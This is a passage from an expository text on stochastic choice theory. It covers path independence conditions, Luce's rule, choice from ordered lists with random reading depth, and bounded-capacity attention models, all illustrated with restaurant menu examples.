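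Kalai and Megiddo also proved that, under Plott's condition, the average choice from any menu equals the average choice from some pair of options. Suppose a diner sometimes orders each of three recipes that don't lie on a line. The average choice then lies strictly inside the triangle they form, but the average choice from any pair lies on an edge. So Plott's condition also rules out giving every option on such a menu a positive probability.

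According to *Choice, hull, continuity and fidelity* (1988), the impossibility disappears if the choice need not be a single point. For example, the map that takes each menu to the set of all mixtures of its options is continuous. It also gives the same set whether it is applied to two menus combined, or to each menu separately and then to the combined results. As Hamze Bajgiran and Echenique note, this map is central to Dekel and colleagues' model of menus of lotteries, in which adding mixtures of a menu's options to the menu doesn't make it better.

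### A weaker condition that gives Luce's rule

Ahn and colleagues weaken Plott's condition. Under partial path independence, if A and B have no options in common, ρ*(A ∪ B) must lie somewhere on the line segment between ρ*(A) and ρ*(B). In the chilli example, the direct average of 1 lies between 0.5 and 2, with a weight of 2/3 on 0.5 and 1/3 on 2.

Their main theorem applies to options in a space with at least two dimensions. An average choice then comes from Luce's rule with a continuous u if and only if it satisfies partial path independence, continuity and interiority. Interiority corresponds to every option having a positive probability.

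Luce's rule satisfies partial path independence because the average choice from A ∪ B is the average of ρ*(A) and ρ*(B), weighted by the total weight of the options on each menu. A long menu therefore counts for more than a short one with the same average weight per option, which Plott's condition rules out.

The main idea for the other direction is that choices from small menus determine choices from larger ones. Let a and b be two options in A. By partial path independence, ρ*(A) lies on the segment from a to ρ*(A − a) and also on the segment from b to ρ*(A − b). If we choose a and b at suitable corners, the segments cross at only one point, which must be ρ*(A).

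Random utility models usually violate the weaker condition too. In the earlier example from Im's slides, diners choosing from {steak, chicken} order steak with probability .7 and chicken with probability .3. If we treat the dishes as lotteries with certain outcomes, partial path independence requires the odds of steak against chicken to stay at 7 to 3 when fish is added, but they become .6 to .2, or 3 to 1.

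The theorem requires continuity only when an option approaches a point that isn't already on the menu, because Luce's rule can jump when two options become identical. Suppose a menu has curries with 0 and 2 spoons of chilli and equal weights, so that the average is 1. Adding an equally weighted curry with 0.001 spoons lowers the average to about 0.67. The average stays near 0.67 as the new curry approaches the mild one, but returns to 1 if the two become identical, because a set can't contain the same curry twice. This is the red and blue bus puzzle again.

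Average choices are also easier to test than odds. Luce estimated that a reliable test of constant odds would need several thousand observations. Ahn and colleagues show that the sampling variance of estimated odds can be arbitrarily large, while the variance of the average is bounded. But the average can hide how people chose. If a menu offers steak, chicken and a coin flip between them, the average is the same whether everyone takes the coin flip or half the diners order steak and half order chicken.

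### Choosing from a list

A person may also compare options in an order of their own. In *List-rationalizable choice* (2016), the chooser has a fixed list in mind, compares the first two available options on it, and then compares each winner with the next option. The diner with cyclic tastes does this if they always compare steak and chicken first and leave fish until last. Data on choices from menus are enough to test this model because the list never changes.

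A restaurant can reorder the dishes on its menu without changing which dishes it offers. Rubinstein and Salant characterise people who have one preference and use the order of the list only to break ties, choosing either the first or the last of the best options. If every order is equally likely and two dishes tie for best, such a person chooses each half the time.

A list has a larger effect on people who don't finish reading it. Ishii, Kovach and Ülkü (2020), in *A Model of Stochastic Choice From Lists*, study data in which all the lists contain the same options in different orders. The person reads down to a random depth k and then chooses from the first k options. If δ(k) is the probability of depth k, and Lₖ is the set of the first k options on list L, the person chooses a with probability

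Σₖ δ(k) ρ(a, Lₖ).

The choice rule ρ can come from one fixed preference, random preferences or something else. Ishii and colleagues show that choices from lists reveal both the depth probabilities and ρ.

Suppose a diner always prefers steak to chicken and chicken to fish, and reads one, two or three dishes from the top of the menu with probabilities .2, .3 and .5. If the menu lists steak first, they always order steak. If it lists fish, then chicken, then steak, each dish is better than the ones before it, so they order the last dish they read. They then order fish, chicken and steak with probabilities .2, .3 and .5, the same as the probabilities of reading one, two and three dishes.

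### Averaging over lists

Suppose every order of the dishes is equally likely, whatever the reading depth. Then the first k dishes on a menu of n are equally likely to be any set of k dishes from it. To an observer who doesn't see the lists, the consideration sets follow an ordinary attention rule that depends only on which dishes are on the menu. Each set of k dishes is the consideration set with probability δ(k) divided by the number of such sets.

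For example, suppose the same diner always reads exactly two dishes.

| Order of the list | Dishes the diner reads | Dish the diner orders |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Steak, chicken, fish | Steak, chicken | Steak |
| Steak, fish, chicken | Steak, fish | Steak |
| Chicken, steak, fish | Chicken, steak | Steak |
| Fish, steak, chicken | Fish, steak | Steak |
| Chicken, fish, steak | Chicken, fish | Chicken |
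| Fish, chicken, steak | Fish, chicken | Chicken |

The diner orders steak with probability 2/3, chicken with probability 1/3 and fish never.

These are the probabilities of the limited-capacity rule that Marchant and Sen (2023), in *Stochastic Choice with Bounded Processing Capacity*, analyse without any lists. The person can process at most k options, where k is at least 2. If the menu has k options or fewer, they pick the best one. If it has more, they consider a random set of k options, with every such set equally likely, and pick the best of those. An option that is better than r others on a menu of n > k options has the probability

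C(r, k − 1) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) here is the number of ways to choose k things from n. With four dishes and k = 2, the probabilities from best to worst are 1/2, 1/3, 1/6 and 0.

The rule has only two parameters, the ranking and the number k, and choices reveal both. The person always picks the better option from a pair, which reveals the ranking. The best option on a longer menu of n options is chosen with probability k/n, which reveals k. Marchant and Sen characterise the rule with six axioms. One is that removing the best option doesn't change the odds between any two others, as long as the person sometimes picks both. In the example with four dishes, the odds of the second dish against the third are 2 to 1 whether or not the best dish is available.

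The rule violates regularity. The diner never orders chicken from {steak, chicken}, but orders it a third of the time when fish is added, because fish sometimes replaces steak among the two dishes they consider. Attention is still monotonic, so an observer who sees the diner order chicken less often when fish is removed correctly infers that the diner prefers chicken to fish.

The set of dishes that the diner sometimes orders isn't path independent either. From the full menu this set is {steak, chicken}, but removing fish, which the diner never orders, reduces it to {steak}. A diner with a fixed ranking could avoid all mistakes by choosing in stages, reading two dishes, remembering the better one and comparing it with the next until they have gone through the whole menu.

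Marchant and Sen note that shoppers in the jam experiment sampled about the same number of jams at both tables, as a fixed capacity would suggest. Their rule doesn't explain why fewer people bought jam at the larger table, because the rule has no default option and the person always chooses something.

### What data on menus leave out

In the table, the list fully determines what the diner who reads two dishes orders, so the diner adds no randomness. A diner who reads everything and wants steak two thirds of the time and chicken one third has the same choice probabilities on the full menu. But if the restaurant always prints steak first, steak's share rises to 1 for the first diner and stays at 2/3 for the second. In this case, choices from other menus can also tell the diners apart, because only the first violates regularity.

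Even with data from all menus, an analyst can infer the wrong reading depth if some lists are more common than others. Suppose a delivery app puts steak first for half of its customers and uses a random order for the rest, and everyone reads two dishes. Steak's share of orders from the full menu is then 1/2 + 1/2 × 2/3 = 5/6, and chicken's is 1/6. An analyst who assumes that all lists are equally likely would conclude from these shares that half of the customers read two dishes and half read all three. Choices from pairs don't help, since everyone reads both dishes and picks the better one. Only a record of the lists would reveal the error, because people who read two dishes never order steak when it comes last.

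At the other extreme, the order of the list may never change. If a restaurant always prints fish, then chicken, then steak, the diner who reads only the first two dishes always orders chicken from the full menu and steak from {chicken, steak}. These choices are deterministic, but no single preference would explain them if the diner considered every dish on each menu.

An analyst who knows the order in which people see options can rule out many consideration sets. *Attention Overload* (2021) models people who search an observed list from top to bottom, so anyone who considers an option has also considered every available option above it. With ten options, this leaves only ten possible non-empty consideration sets instead of 1,023. The probability of reading on can depend on how many options remain, since a long list may discourage people from continuing. If groups see different lists, the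 analyst can study each group separately only if the data record which list it saw.
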